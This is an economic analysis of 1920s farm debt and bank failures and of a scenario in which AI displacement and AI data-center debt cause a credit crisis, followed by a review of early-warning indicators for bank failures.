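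Other economists stress the fall in farmers' spending. Jakob Madsen, in a 2001 study of 16 countries that Kennedy cites, found that falling farm prices helped explain the general fall in prices and output, and that they reduced consumption and investment. Farm prices also fall when people elsewhere have less to spend, so it is hard to tell how much of the link reflects the effect of farms on the rest of the economy.

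Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland argued in 2021 that falling crop prices reduce total spending when farmers are in debt, because the farmers cut their spending by more than food buyers increase theirs. Suppose lower prices move $100 from a farmer to families in the city. The farmer, who is close to losing his land, cuts his spending by $90, while the families spend $60 of their gain and save the rest. Total spending falls by $30. Car sales fell most in crop-growing areas, and Hausman and his colleagues estimated that this process could account for 10 to 30 percent of the fall in American output in 1930.

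That is a large share of one bad year, but it concerns the second collapse in farm prices, which came when the Depression was already under way. Debts left over from the 1910s made the collapse more harmful but didn't start it.

In *Not Guilty?* (2005), the economic historian Giovanni Federico rejected the common view that overproduction on the world's farms in the 1920s helped cause the Depression. American figures partly support him, since farm prices held up until the crash of 1929. Farmers also earned only about 9 percent of national income by then, so a further 10 percent fall in their income would have reduced the national total by less than 1 percent. A shock of that size could have made a slowdown slightly worse, but it could hardly have caused the Depression unless other causes contributed a great deal.

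Both sides can be largely right. Farm distress in the 1920s was too small to cause the Depression, but the debts and weak banks it left behind made the fall in prices after 1929 more destructive. The size of this effect is uncertain because by 1931 the troubles of farmers, factories and banks were making one another worse.

### Kennedy's theory of coal, oil and railroads

The glut of farmland is only one part of Kennedy's account of the Depression. He traces the stock market boom, the crash, the collapse of industry and the bank failures to the change from coal to oil.

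His evidence on the boom is that shares in oil-using industries rose most. Between 1926 and September 1929, shares of airplane makers rose about 13-fold and those of farm machinery companies more than fourfold. But shares of radio and phonograph companies, which didn't depend on oil, rose sevenfold, and those of oil producers rose only about as much as the market. This looks like an ordinary boom in new technologies, some of which used oil.

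Kennedy also argues that the discovery of oil set off the crash. On October 22 and 23, 1929, newspapers reported oil price cuts averaging 55 percent after deeper drilling in California, and the crash began on October 24. But share prices had been falling since early September, and cheaper fuel should have helped airlines and tractor makers, whose shares also fell.

The argument about industry rests on the rising real price of coal. Kennedy calculates that coal became about a third more expensive relative to other goods from October 1929 to February 1933, and argues that this made steel and machinery more expensive and discouraged investment. In dollars, though, the price of coal fell 14 percent and the price of steel fell 20 percent. Their real prices rose only because the average price of all commodities fell 38 percent. In a slump, large industrial producers often cut output sooner than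 prices, while farmers keep producing and accept the market price. The gap between steel and wheat prices is therefore at least partly a result of the Depression.

Kennedy offers two statistical tests. The first comes from a 1989 paper by the economist Pierre Perron, who found that the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 permanently altered the paths of major American economic series. Kennedy reads this as evidence that energy caused both, but Perron's method can detect a lasting change in 1929 without identifying its cause. In the second test, past changes in coal prices help predict industrial production in the 1930s. This doesn't establish that coal prices caused the changes in production, because a price can respond early to the same fall in demand that later shuts factories.

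His claim about railroad bonds bears most directly on banks. In 1929 railroads made up 24 percent of the country's capital outside housing, and banks held their bonds as safe investments. Trucks and cars were taking the railroads' traffic, and in 1931 ground transport used more energy from oil than from coal for the first time. If the imaginary bank's $100,000 of bonds were all railroad bonds and lost half their value, the bank would lose half its capital, even if every farmer kept paying. Such a loss on assets would reach banks far from any farm.

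Kennedy cites his 2026 work with Daniel Schiffman, which found that the decline of the railroads contributed substantially to bank failures in the 1930s. They used bankers' papers, monthly bank failure figures and records of state banks in Massachusetts. Massachusetts is a useful case because farming mattered little there, so losses on farm loans can't explain much of what happened to its banks.

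It is harder to show that the change from coal to oil ruined the bonds. Railroads earned their money by carrying coal, steel, grain and manufactured goods, and shipments of all of these fell after 1929. Even a railroad with no competition from trucks would have struggled to pay its bondholders in 1932. Trucks probably made the fall in bond prices worse, but the Depression explains why the bonds collapsed when they did. Rural banks had been failing for a decade by then.

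## The scenario of an AI-led credit crisis and the objections to it

In *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, the investment research firm CitriniResearch (2026) set out the fullest modern case that losses caused by AI would spread much further than those from the bank failures of the 1920s, which did most of their damage in the countryside. The essay, published in February 2026, is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. CitriniResearch calls this a scenario, not a prediction.

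### The imagined crisis of 2028

The story has six steps:

1. Layoffs raise profits. Companies start replacing office workers in early 2026 and put much of the savings into more AI. A company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
2. Households spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People like her push down pay in the jobs they move into, and colleagues who still have jobs save more in case they are next.
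3. Companies with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their profits, which costs more people their jobs.
4. Software companies start defaulting on private loans in the third quarter of 2027, because their customers have cut staff or built their own software. Lenders to Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, value a $5 billion loan at 58 cents on the dollar.
5. The losses reach life insurers. Managers of private credit funds had bought insurers and lent out the savings of people with annuities, which are contracts that pay an income in retirement. State regulators demand more capital against these loans, and markets crash in November 2027.
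6. Homeowners with excellent credit scores run through their savings. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11 percent in a year in San Francisco and 8 percent in Austin, and late payments are rising.

The memo ends before mortgages default in large numbers. If they do, CitriniResearch expects shares to fall about as far as in the 2008 crisis, when they fell 57 percent.

This scenario adds lenders to the trap in which ten firms lay off each other's customers. CitriniResearch argues that the loop has "no natural brake". In an ordinary recession, builders who have put up too many houses stop building, interest rates fall, and construction eventually resumes. But AI keeps improving and getting cheaper during the slump, so employers always have a reason to cut more jobs.

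### The scenario's first dates

Some of the scenario's events should already have happened. In it, ServiceNow reports in October 2026 that growth in its new business has slowed from 23 to 14 percent, because its customers have cut staff and canceled the matching software seats. The real ServiceNow has said its active seats are rising. In the scenario, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds also starts to fall from 4.3 percent in late 2026, as investors see that consumers will spend less. Rates have risen instead, and in late November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put government bond rates near two-decade highs in several advanced economies.

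These misses count against the scenario's speed more than its logic, since its worst events come in 2027 and 2028. Low unemployment in November 2026 is also consistent with the scenario, in which the jobless rate doesn't jump until 2027. In September, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*).

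CitriniResearch's scenario was too optimistic about withdrawals from private credit. Investors were already queuing to leave semi-liquid funds in 2026, before any wave of software defaults. In the scenario, the trouble starts with bad loans, and fund managers reassure everyone that investors can't pull their money out.

### Where the lost wages go

CitriniResearch points out that machines buy no consumer goods, but the people who own and build them do. When the company in the scenario cuts its payroll by $30 million, it pays $15 million more to AI suppliers and keeps the other $15 million, which it can pay out to its owners or use to lower prices for its customers.

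The table shows where that money goes, using invented shares. It leaves out taxes and uses the assumption that owners spend 40 cents of each extra dollar and everyone else spends 90 cents.

| Who gets the $30 million | Amount | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI suppliers' staff, builders and power companies | $10 million | $9.0 million |
| Owners of the company and of its AI suppliers | $12 million | $4.8 million |
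| Customers, through lower prices | $8 million | $7.2 million |
| Total | $30 million | $21.0 million |

The laid-off employees would have spent $27 million. Spending therefore falls by $6 million, a fifth of the lost wages. It falls less if the employees find other work, or if somebody borrows the owners' savings and spends them on a new building.

The loop adds to this first loss. Suppose firms cut wages by 60 cents for every dollar of sales they lose, and workers cut their spending by 90 cents for every dollar of lost pay. Each dollar of lost spending then leads to a further loss of 54 cents, then 29 cents, then 16, for a total of about $2.17. The $6 million loss becomes $13 million. The spiral therefore enlarges the loss but slows down by itself, unless each round is at least as large as the one before. A stream of new layoffs from better AI could keep it going, and the outcome would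 then depend on the pace of displacement, which has so far been slow.

CitriniResearch's estimate of the fall in spending looks too high. It says white-collar workers make up half of employment and about three quarters of discretionary spending, and it estimates that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of these workers stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from layoffs concentrated among the highest earners, or from people who still have jobs but spend less out of fear. Fear can cause such cuts, but it can also fade quickly.

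Workers' share of American income has been falling, as CitriniResearch feared. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half, according to the International Business Times report *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In CitriniResearch's scenario, labor's share falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. The 56 percent seems to come from a broader measure that probably also counts the earnings of the self-employed, so the 49.6 percent can't be used to judge how much of the imagined fall has already happened.

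At the spending rates in the table, shifting 1 percent of gross domestic income from workers to owners lowers spending by half a percent of gross domestic income. That drop is noticeable but far from a depression. Labor's share of income had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the decline.

The objection that someone else receives the money displaced workers lose is a good answer to fears of a collapse in spending, but a much weaker answer to fears about credit. If a dollar moves from a programmer with a mortgage to a shareholder without one, total spending hardly changes, but the mortgage is less likely to be paid. Similarly, farmers lost their land in the 1920s even though city families gained from cheap food.

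### Profits that depend on building data centers

Hyman Minsky held that long booms make finance fragile, because borrowers and lenders take ever larger risks. Randall Wray, an economist who follows Minsky, doubts that owners can keep gaining if all employers replace workers. In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, he uses one of Minsky's equations, in which the profits of companies that sell to consumers come from the wages of people who build things for investment.

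For example, suppose firms that make consumer goods pay $300 million in wages, data center builders pay $100 million, and all the workers spend everything they earn. The consumer-goods firms take in $400 million and make $100 million in profit. If they replace a third of their workers with AI, their wages fall to $200 million and their sales to $300 million, so together they still make $100 million, less whatever they paid for the AI. If data center construction then stops, their sales fall to $200 million, which only covers their wages and leaves no profit.

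The example leaves out spending by owners and by the government, both of which would raise profits. But it weakens the reassuring argument that companies can repay their loans more easily after replacing staff. That is true of a single employer, but if employers across the economy replace staff, their profits may depend on the construction boom. Wray notes that AI-related spending supplied 40 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

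Wray also thinks claims about AI replacing most workers are overstated. Wray expects the crash to come from AI companies that can't earn enough to pay their debts, so the argument mostly supports a different crisis from the one CitriniResearch describes.

### An early model of the loop

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) had already used Australian data to model job losses and falling prices together. Its system dynamics model tracks how quantities build up or drain away over time. In the model, people become unemployed or underemployed faster as firms use more capital per worker, meaning more equipment, software and AI. They leave this group as new jobs appear. A larger group lowers incomes, partly by holding down everyone's pay, while higher productivity lowers some prices.

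Occhipinti and her colleagues measure what people can afford with a consumption index:

consumption index = income per person ÷ [s × p + (1 − s)]

Here s is the share of income that people spend on things AI makes cheaper, and p is the price of those things relative to their starting price. Suppose income falls by 20 percent, and AI cuts prices by 30 percent on 40 percent of what people buy. The divisor is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6, or 0.88, so people can afford 9 percent less than before. The cheaper goods would have to halve in price to make up for the whole loss of income, because housing, education and insurance cost the same as before.

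In the baseline, capital per worker grows by 1.8 percent a year, the Australian average since 1995. The table shows how far three faster rates move the results away from that baseline by 2050:

| Yearly growth in capital per worker | Unemployed and underemployed people | Income per person | Consumption index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | +38% | −13% | −7% |
| 7% | +100% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | +138% | −32% | −28% |

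In the 4 percent case, the range of results barely includes no loss of consumption. A separate test used growth of 11 percent a year to represent AI replacing a quarter of all work. In that test, new jobs would have to appear at least 10.8 times as fast as usual to keep consumption from falling below the baseline over 20 years.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Occhipinti and colleagues assumed the curves that link capital to job loss, and job loss to pay. Their formula for income has no term for the extra profits that AI earns, so the money that goes to owners in the table above is not counted. They also treat estimates that AI could affect a quarter of work as estimates that it would replace a quarter. Their baseline, with no AI boom, has Australian incomes falling until 2050, which is an odd starting point. The model is useful for showing how much cheaper goods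 would have to become to protect living standards, but I would put little weight on the 10.8 figure.

### Prime mortgages and insured deposits

The mortgage step of the scenario is weaker than the price falls in San Francisco suggest. Unemployment of 10.2 percent would be about 6 points above the November 2026 rate. Based on the Philadelphia Fed's estimates for ordinary job losses, that increase would raise the mortgage default rate by 0.25 to 1 percentage point. CitriniResearch puts all American home mortgages at about $13 trillion, so one point would be about $130 billion of loans. If lenders lost 40 percent of that, their losses would be about $52 billion.

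Permanent displacement could be much worse. If 6 percent of borrowers lost their jobs for good and half of them defaulted, lenders would lose about $156 billion, or twice that if the displaced workers were high earners with large loans. American banks have more than $2 trillion of capital, and the federally controlled companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee a large part of the mortgages. These losses could ruin a bank that specialized in large mortgages around Seattle, but they would not bring down the banking system by themselves.

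Banks also entered 2026 in good shape. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from its spring stability report, showed their tangible common equity, roughly the shareholders' money that could absorb losses, rising relative to assets. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's latest report, reported that bank capital was near record levels in November by regulators' measures. But banks still had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate loans and bonds, which lose value when long-term interest rates rise.

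Unrealized losses like these helped to destroy Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of that bank's deposits were over the limit. Regulators then protected all the deposits. Families with ordinary savings, unlike the farm families of the 1920s, have little reason to run, but a company with $5 million in its account has a strong one. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's November 16 warning that AI agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond.

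Life insurers have weaker protection. State guarantee funds cover annuities, commonly up to $250,000, but they usually raise the money from surviving insurers after one fails. Customers who cash in an annuity early generally pay a penalty, which slows a run but doesn't rule one out.

In the scenario, higher capital requirements hurt insurers more than loan defaults do, and the arithmetic supports this. An insurer might have $100 billion of assets, $8 billion of capital and $15 billion in private loans. Suppose 13 percent of those loans are to software companies, the top of the range that fund managers give in the scenario. If 30 percent of the software loans default and the insurer recovers half, it loses about $290 million, under 4 percent of its capital. But if regulators raise the capital required against all its private loans from 5 to 10 percent, it needs another $750 million of capital.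 When many insurers need more capital at once, they may all try to sell the same loans.

### What central banks and governments could do

Central banks normally respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, but in late 2026 high inflation would complicate that. A Federal Reserve speech in June put inflation at 3.8 percent and rising, and the ECB reported in November that major central banks were raising rates. A collapse in spending would lower inflation and make room for cuts, though they might come some months late if energy stayed expensive.

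Rate cuts would help some borrowers far more than others. Most private loans have floating rates, so a software company that owes $200 million would save $6 million a year from a cut of three percentage points. A homeowner with a fixed-rate American mortgage has to refinance to benefit, and lenders rarely refinance someone without a job. CitriniResearch is right that lower rates wouldn't bring back the product manager's salary. But they could still stop a fall in asset prices from ruining solvent lenders, so the financial system could survive even if she stayed out of work.

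Only governments can replace lost pay on a large scale. In the scenario, Congress argues over direct payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing while federal tax receipts run 12 percent below projections. A tax shortfall is plausible. An unmarried American earning $150,000 brings the federal government nearly $50,000 in income and payroll taxes, counting the employer's part. The same $150,000 as company profit brings in $31,500 at the 21 percent corporate rate, or less if the company can deduct what it spends on data centers. Taxes on dividends recover some of the difference.

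Congress can act fast when it wants to, and it passed its main pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared an emergency in March 2020. CitriniResearch replies that everyone expected the pandemic to end, and that unemployment benefits are meant for people who will soon find similar work. Payments to people whose occupation has shrunk for good would cost more every year. Governments would also have to borrow when investors are already demanding high interest rates, and the Bank of England says rising public debt reduces governments' ability to respond to shocks.

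Minsky proposed that the central bank lend freely in a panic and that the Treasury pay for a job for anyone who wants one. Wray thinks the rich would block payments to people who don't work. The pandemic relief and the rescue of depositors in 2023 suggest that the United States would intervene. Help for depositors would probably come within days, but lasting help for displaced workers would probably come much later, if at all.

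### The official view of AI debt

Regulators worry more about borrowing to pay for AI than about the workers AI might replace. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Fed's first in years to include a section on borrowing for data centers. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. This was about 31 percent of the year's borrowing by creditworthy companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent. More than $1.1 trillion of such public debt was outstanding.

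Even these totals are incomplete because they leave out some privately placed debt, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), which gives $599 billion as a separate estimate for the year. The Bank of England looked only at bonds from the largest cloud companies and expected more than $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The estimates differ mostly because they include different borrowers and kinds of debt. By the Bank of England's estimate, borrowing more than doubles in a year.

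Borrowing will probably keep growing, because some very profitable companies now spend more than they take in. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. In a scenario by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, American AI infrastructure costs $10.3 trillion through 2032. A later version puts the cost at nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

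The Fed reports that seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have made $3 trillion of commitments that they don't record as debt. More than $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started yet. The rest consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and guarantees to cover the difference if chips or buildings sell for less than an agreed value.

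The $3 trillion is a maximum, and it adds up future payments without discounting them. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion, although at 6 percent interest those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the seven firms' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up about 4 percent, or roughly $120 billion.

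Less creditworthy developers, however, borrow against those leases to build the data centers. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of that debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, private credit funds and the power companies involved. A 5 percent loss would be about $50 billion, which their capital could absorb.

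Barr gave much the same assessment in the November 16 speech. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Barr was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. Barr was more concerned about hedge funds, which invest with borrowed money. If AI shares fell sharply, the funds might have to sell quickly to repay their lenders, pushing prices down further and forcing more sales. Hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, according to 樊.

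Households look fairly safe in the same report. Their debt has been shrinking relative to the economy and is below its historical median, and most homeowners have a lot of equity. Although late payments on car loans are well above their median, American households are better protected than they were before 2008. But these figures describe people who mostly still have jobs, so they are limited evidence of how households would cope with losing them.

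The Fed also surveyed 23 people at banks, investment funds and other firms, and 87 percent named AI as a serious risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their worries as cyberattacks, complex financing and an earnings slowdown that drags down share prices, but does not mention displaced borrowers. The ECB takes a similar view of Europe, where it says banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets and have ample cash and capital. Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh has staff modeling AI scenarios that range from a boom to a disappointment.

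### Could both kinds of loss arrive together?

Lenders can lose money because AI works or because it doesn't:

| | AI replaces many workers | AI earns too little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who struggles to pay | Displaced workers, call centers, older software companies | Data-center developers, AI start-ups |
| Who holds the loans | Mortgage lenders, banks, private credit funds, life insurers | Bond funds, banks, private credit funds, life insurers |
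| Who is better off | Companies that adopt AI, their owners and customers | Workers in exposed jobs, older software companies |

These outcomes appear to offset each other. If employers replace millions of people with AI, they will pay AI companies a great deal, and data centers will collect their rent. If AI disappoints, programmers will keep their jobs and keep paying their mortgages. A bank that holds both data center loans and mortgages would then be partly hedged.

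The hedge depends on the price of AI, and CitriniResearch uses two very different prices. The company that cut $30 million of wages spent an extra $15 million on AI, or 50 cents per dollar of pay saved. Elsewhere in the memo, AI does the work of the product manager paid $180,000 a year for $200 a month, or just over 1 cent per dollar.

At $200 a month for each replaced worker, revenue from replacing workers can't cover the cost of the data centers. Repaying $1.1 trillion over ten years at 6 percent interest takes about $150 billion a year. Each replaced worker brings in $2,400 a year, so AI companies would need to replace about 62 million people, more than a third of all American workers, just to cover the debt. They have other customers, and the largest borrowers earn plenty from advertising, shopping and cloud services. But competition could push AI prices low enough to displace many workers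 and too low for the weaker developers to repay their loans, in which case the outcomes in both columns of the table would occur.

The chips make this more likely because they lose value quickly. Wray points out that no one knows what a used AI chip will be worth in three years, when a lender might have to sell it, and that Alphabet has sold 100-year bonds to pay for data centers. Cheap computing after a bust could also speed up displacement, since employers looking for savings in a recession might get AI at a discount. The fiber-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom lay mostly unused for years, and later companies got it cheaply.

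A third connection is spending. As long as AI companies keep building, their construction workers and suppliers replace some of the spending that displaced workers have cut. If lenders lose patience and construction stops, the employers who replaced their staff lose these workers and suppliers as customers too. At the same time, falling share prices would lead richer households, who do a large part of the country's spending, to spend less.

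The same investors could also take both losses. Life insurers and private credit funds hold loans to software companies and the riskier debt of data centers. A fund that has to sell its data-center loans to pay departing investors might also sell its software loans, and other holders would then have to mark theirs down. The Bank of England thinks AI financing is deepening such links between markets, although spillovers have been limited so far.

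The two kinds of loss would cause systemic stress only if AI displaced workers much faster than it has so far, sold at prices low enough to ruin its suppliers, and inflation or politics held back a rescue. This combination is possible but less likely than either loss alone. A sharp fall in AI investment is the more likely of the two in the next year or so, because investors' doubts could cause it without any change in the labor market. Large-scale defaults by displaced workers would take longer to develop, because most of the workers at risk still have their jobs and those who have lost them usually have savings to use up first.

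## Early warning indicators and how far to trust them

Mass defaults by displaced workers would take months or years to build up, as farm defaults did after 1920. Banks could use that time to raise capital, and governments could prepare help for households, but only if they recognized what was happening. An early warning indicator is a measurement that tends to move before financial trouble arrives. A good one moves early enough for someone to act on it, misses few crises and gives few false alarms. Many indicators rise before crises, but most also rise in years when no crisis follows.

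### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a country has a crisis in 4 years out of every 100, roughly the long-run rate in rich countries. An indicator gives an alarm before 80 percent of crisis years, and also in 20 percent of quiet years.

| Years per century | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Quiet | 19.2 | 76.8 | 96 |
| Total | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 |

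Only 3.2 of the 22.4 alarms, or one in seven, are correct. The indicator catches most crises, but quiet years outnumber crisis years 24 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. The chance of a crisis in any given year is 4 percent, but it is 14 percent when there is an alarm and 1 percent when there isn't. Suppose extra bank capital costs the economy $10 billion a year and would reduce the damage from a crisis by $100 billion. At a 4 percent chance of a crisis, the capital saves $4 billion a year on average, which is less than it costs, but at 14 percent it saves $14 billion.

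Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of an alarm far more than catching the crises the indicator misses. If the indicator caught every crisis, an alarm would be right 17 percent of the time. If it still missed a fifth of crises but gave false alarms in only 5 percent of quiet years, an alarm would be right 40 percent of the time.

### What a banker could have seen in 1921

The signs of farm trouble came in a clear order, but much of that order is visible only in hindsight. Crop prices began to fall in 1920, voluntary farm sales dropped below their 1915 level in 1921, and involuntary transfers started to rise in 1922. Bank suspensions peaked in 1926. The figures for farm sales come from the federal project that traced old deeds in 1936 and 1937. Messer and Rieder report that in an early trial of the method, a team of four needed six hours to piece together the history of ten farms.

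| Measure | Could a banker see it in 1921? | Did it mark out the counties that lost banks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop prices | Yes | Weakly, since nearly every crop fell |
| Futures prices | Yes | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Land prices | Yes, from the 1920 census | Yes, best of all |
| Mortgage debt | Yes, from the 1920 census | Partly |
| Length of loans | For his own bank | Unclear, since only regional averages survive |
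| Deposits | For his own bank | Yes, but with less warning |
| Involuntary transfers | No | For national banks, less clearly for state banks |

Crop prices gave the earliest warning but were a weak guide to which banks would close. Messer and Rieder estimate that when a county's crop prices fell by 63 percent, creditors took about 5.7 more farms per 1,000 in the following year. Ten more involuntary transfers per 1,000 farms were associated with a bank suspension rate about 0.5 percentage points higher. Through foreclosures alone, a price fall of that size would have raised the average suspension rate only from 2.3 percent a year to about 2.6 percent.

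The same price fall was more dangerous where farmers were already in debt. It led to about 7 more involuntary transfers per 1,000 farms in a county where every farm had a mortgage than in a county where none did. Between a county where 60 percent of farms had mortgages and one where 30 percent did, the difference would be about 2 per 1,000. One extra bank per 1,000 people was also associated with about 6 more transfers per 1,000 farms, and the number of banks in a county was easy to observe.

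A banker could have used loan lengths to estimate when trouble would arrive. If the average loan in the South ran for 1.4 years, most loans from the 1919 peak would have come due by 1921. Loan lengths are a weaker guide to where banks would fail, because New England, where loans ran longest, also differed from the South in its crops, cities and laws.

Futures prices added information about whether the price collapse would last. But the corn futures price is the same for all corn counties, so it could distinguish them from cotton counties but not from each other.

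Deposits were more closely linked to bank closures than foreclosures were, though withdrawals are often an early stage of the failure itself. Some of the risk also came from state law, which affected how many new banks opened, and new banks were the most likely to close. In states that required more than $10,000 of capital to open a bank, a given rise in crop prices led to half as many new banks as in other states, according to a summary of Jaremski and Wheelock's work by AIER, an American research institute.

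Land prices were the best guide. But if a doubling of land prices raised a state bank's risk of closing from 15 to 26 percent, roughly the effect that Jaremski and Wheelock found, nearly three quarters of the state banks in places with such a boom would still have survived. A cautious banker in 1921 could have identified the dangerous counties, but not which of their banks would fail.

### Credit booms and debt payments

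In a 2012 study of 14 rich countries since 1870, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that rapid growth in bank lending was the most useful predictor of national banking crises. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues found that when credit and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years, among either businesses or households, the chance of a crisis starting in the next three years was about 40 percent. It was about 7 percent when neither had grown unusually fast.

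Credit booms do not predict crises everywhere. Eberhardt and Presbitero's *Commodity Prices and Banking Crises* found that in 60 low-income countries, credit booms played no significant role, while volatile commodity prices did predict crises. In these countries, as in the farm counties of the 1920s, banks' borrowers depend on a few products whose prices they can't control. An indicator that worked in one financial system may therefore fail in another, and no past crisis came from software displacing office workers.

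The debt-service ratio, the share of income spent on interest and repayments, tends to give its clearest warning a year or two before a crisis. Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that it predicted crises better than credit growth over that period, while credit growth relative to the economy did better further ahead. But a national ratio can hide a shock that hits a few occupations. Suppose 100 households each earn $5,000 a month and pay $1,500 on their debts, a ratio of 30 percent. If five of them lose half their income, their ratio doubles to 60 percent, but the ratio for all 100 rises only to 30.8 percent.

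American households don't currently show a credit boom. Their total debt rose about 1.6 percent in nine months, from $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025 to $19.1 trillion in September 2026. Borrowing to build data centers has grown much faster. On this evidence, the classic warning signs point to the debts of AI companies and data-center developers, but reveal little about the debts of the people whom AI might displace.

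### The accounts of banks that later failed

Individual bank failures are easier to predict than national crises. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Failing banks had usually lent heavily some years earlier, and then their losses grew. Among banks that failed after 1959, bad loans rose by about 10 percentage points in the five years before failure, and the ratio of capital to assets fell by 8 points.

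These banks also came to rely on expensive funding. A sound bank gets much of its money from ordinary checking accounts, which cost it little. A bank that is losing money, or growing faster than its customers' deposits, has to attract savers with higher rates or borrow from other institutions. Correia and his colleagues combined a measure of this reliance with a measure of insolvency risk based on profits. A bank in the worst 5 percent on both had a more than 25 percent chance of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average.

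The forecasts were scored by how often they rated a bank that was about to fail as riskier than one that wasn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. The forecasts scored 86 percent before federal deposit insurance and between 90 and 95 percent since 1959. A score of 90 percent does not mean that 90 percent of alarms are right. Of 100 banks with a 25 percent chance of failing within three years, about 75 will still be open at the end. Added together, the forecasts for all banks accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the national failure rate, so waves of failures were partly predictable too.

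Correia and his colleagues conclude that banks fail mainly because of losses, and that runs usually bring down banks that were already insolvent. They calculate that before deposit insurance, runs on banks that could otherwise have repaid everyone explain fewer than 8 percent of failures if closing a bank destroyed none of its value, and 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth.

This seems to conflict with Messer and Rieder, who think that lost deposits were the main cause of the rural failures of the 1920s. The findings differ partly because Correia and his colleagues' early data cover only national banks. Most banks that failed in the 1920s had state charters, and Messer and Rieder found that withdrawals had the strongest effect among those. Correia and his colleagues also left out banks less than three years old, the kind most likely to close after 1920. The two studies count official explanations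 differently as well. In Messer and Rieder's count, officials blamed withdrawals or exhausted reserves for almost a quarter of national bank suspensions, while Correia and his colleagues put runs and shortages of cash at under 2 percent of the failures that officials classified up to 1937. The disagreement matters less for early warning than it seems to, because banks that depend on costly funding tend to have losses and to be vulnerable to withdrawals.

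The forecasts give years of warning partly because depositors are slow to react. If customers read a bank's financial statements carefully and left at the first bad sign, the bank would fail almost at once. If AI agents speed up withdrawals, as Barr has warned they might, supervisors could still identify weak banks from their statements just as accurately but have much less time to act.

### Two years before a missed mortgage payment

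A bank's accounts show losses only after its borrowers have started to struggle, so signs of trouble should appear earlier in the borrowers' own finances. *Consumers' Path to Mortgage Delinquency* (Zhao, Witts and Xiao, 2026), a Bank of Canada study, follows the credit records of more than 9 million Canadian mortgage holders from 2015 to 2024. It compares people who fell at least 30 days behind on their mortgage, after two years without a missed payment, with borrowers who had kept up.

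About two years before the missed mortgage payment, these households began using more of their available credit on cards and credit lines. Between one and two years before, they began to miss payments on the cards, and later on car loans and other debts. These changes sped up in the final six months. The share behind on their cards rose by as much as 20 percentage points in a year, while the other borrowers' use of credit hardly changed. People usually stop paying other lenders first because they could lose the house if they miss mortgage payments.

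Zhao and her colleagues built a forecast from these signs using data up to 2019, and it tracked mortgage arrears well through 2024, a period that included the pandemic. Their test compares how far actual and predicted arrears moved from the average, so it is better evidence for the forecast's timing than for its level.

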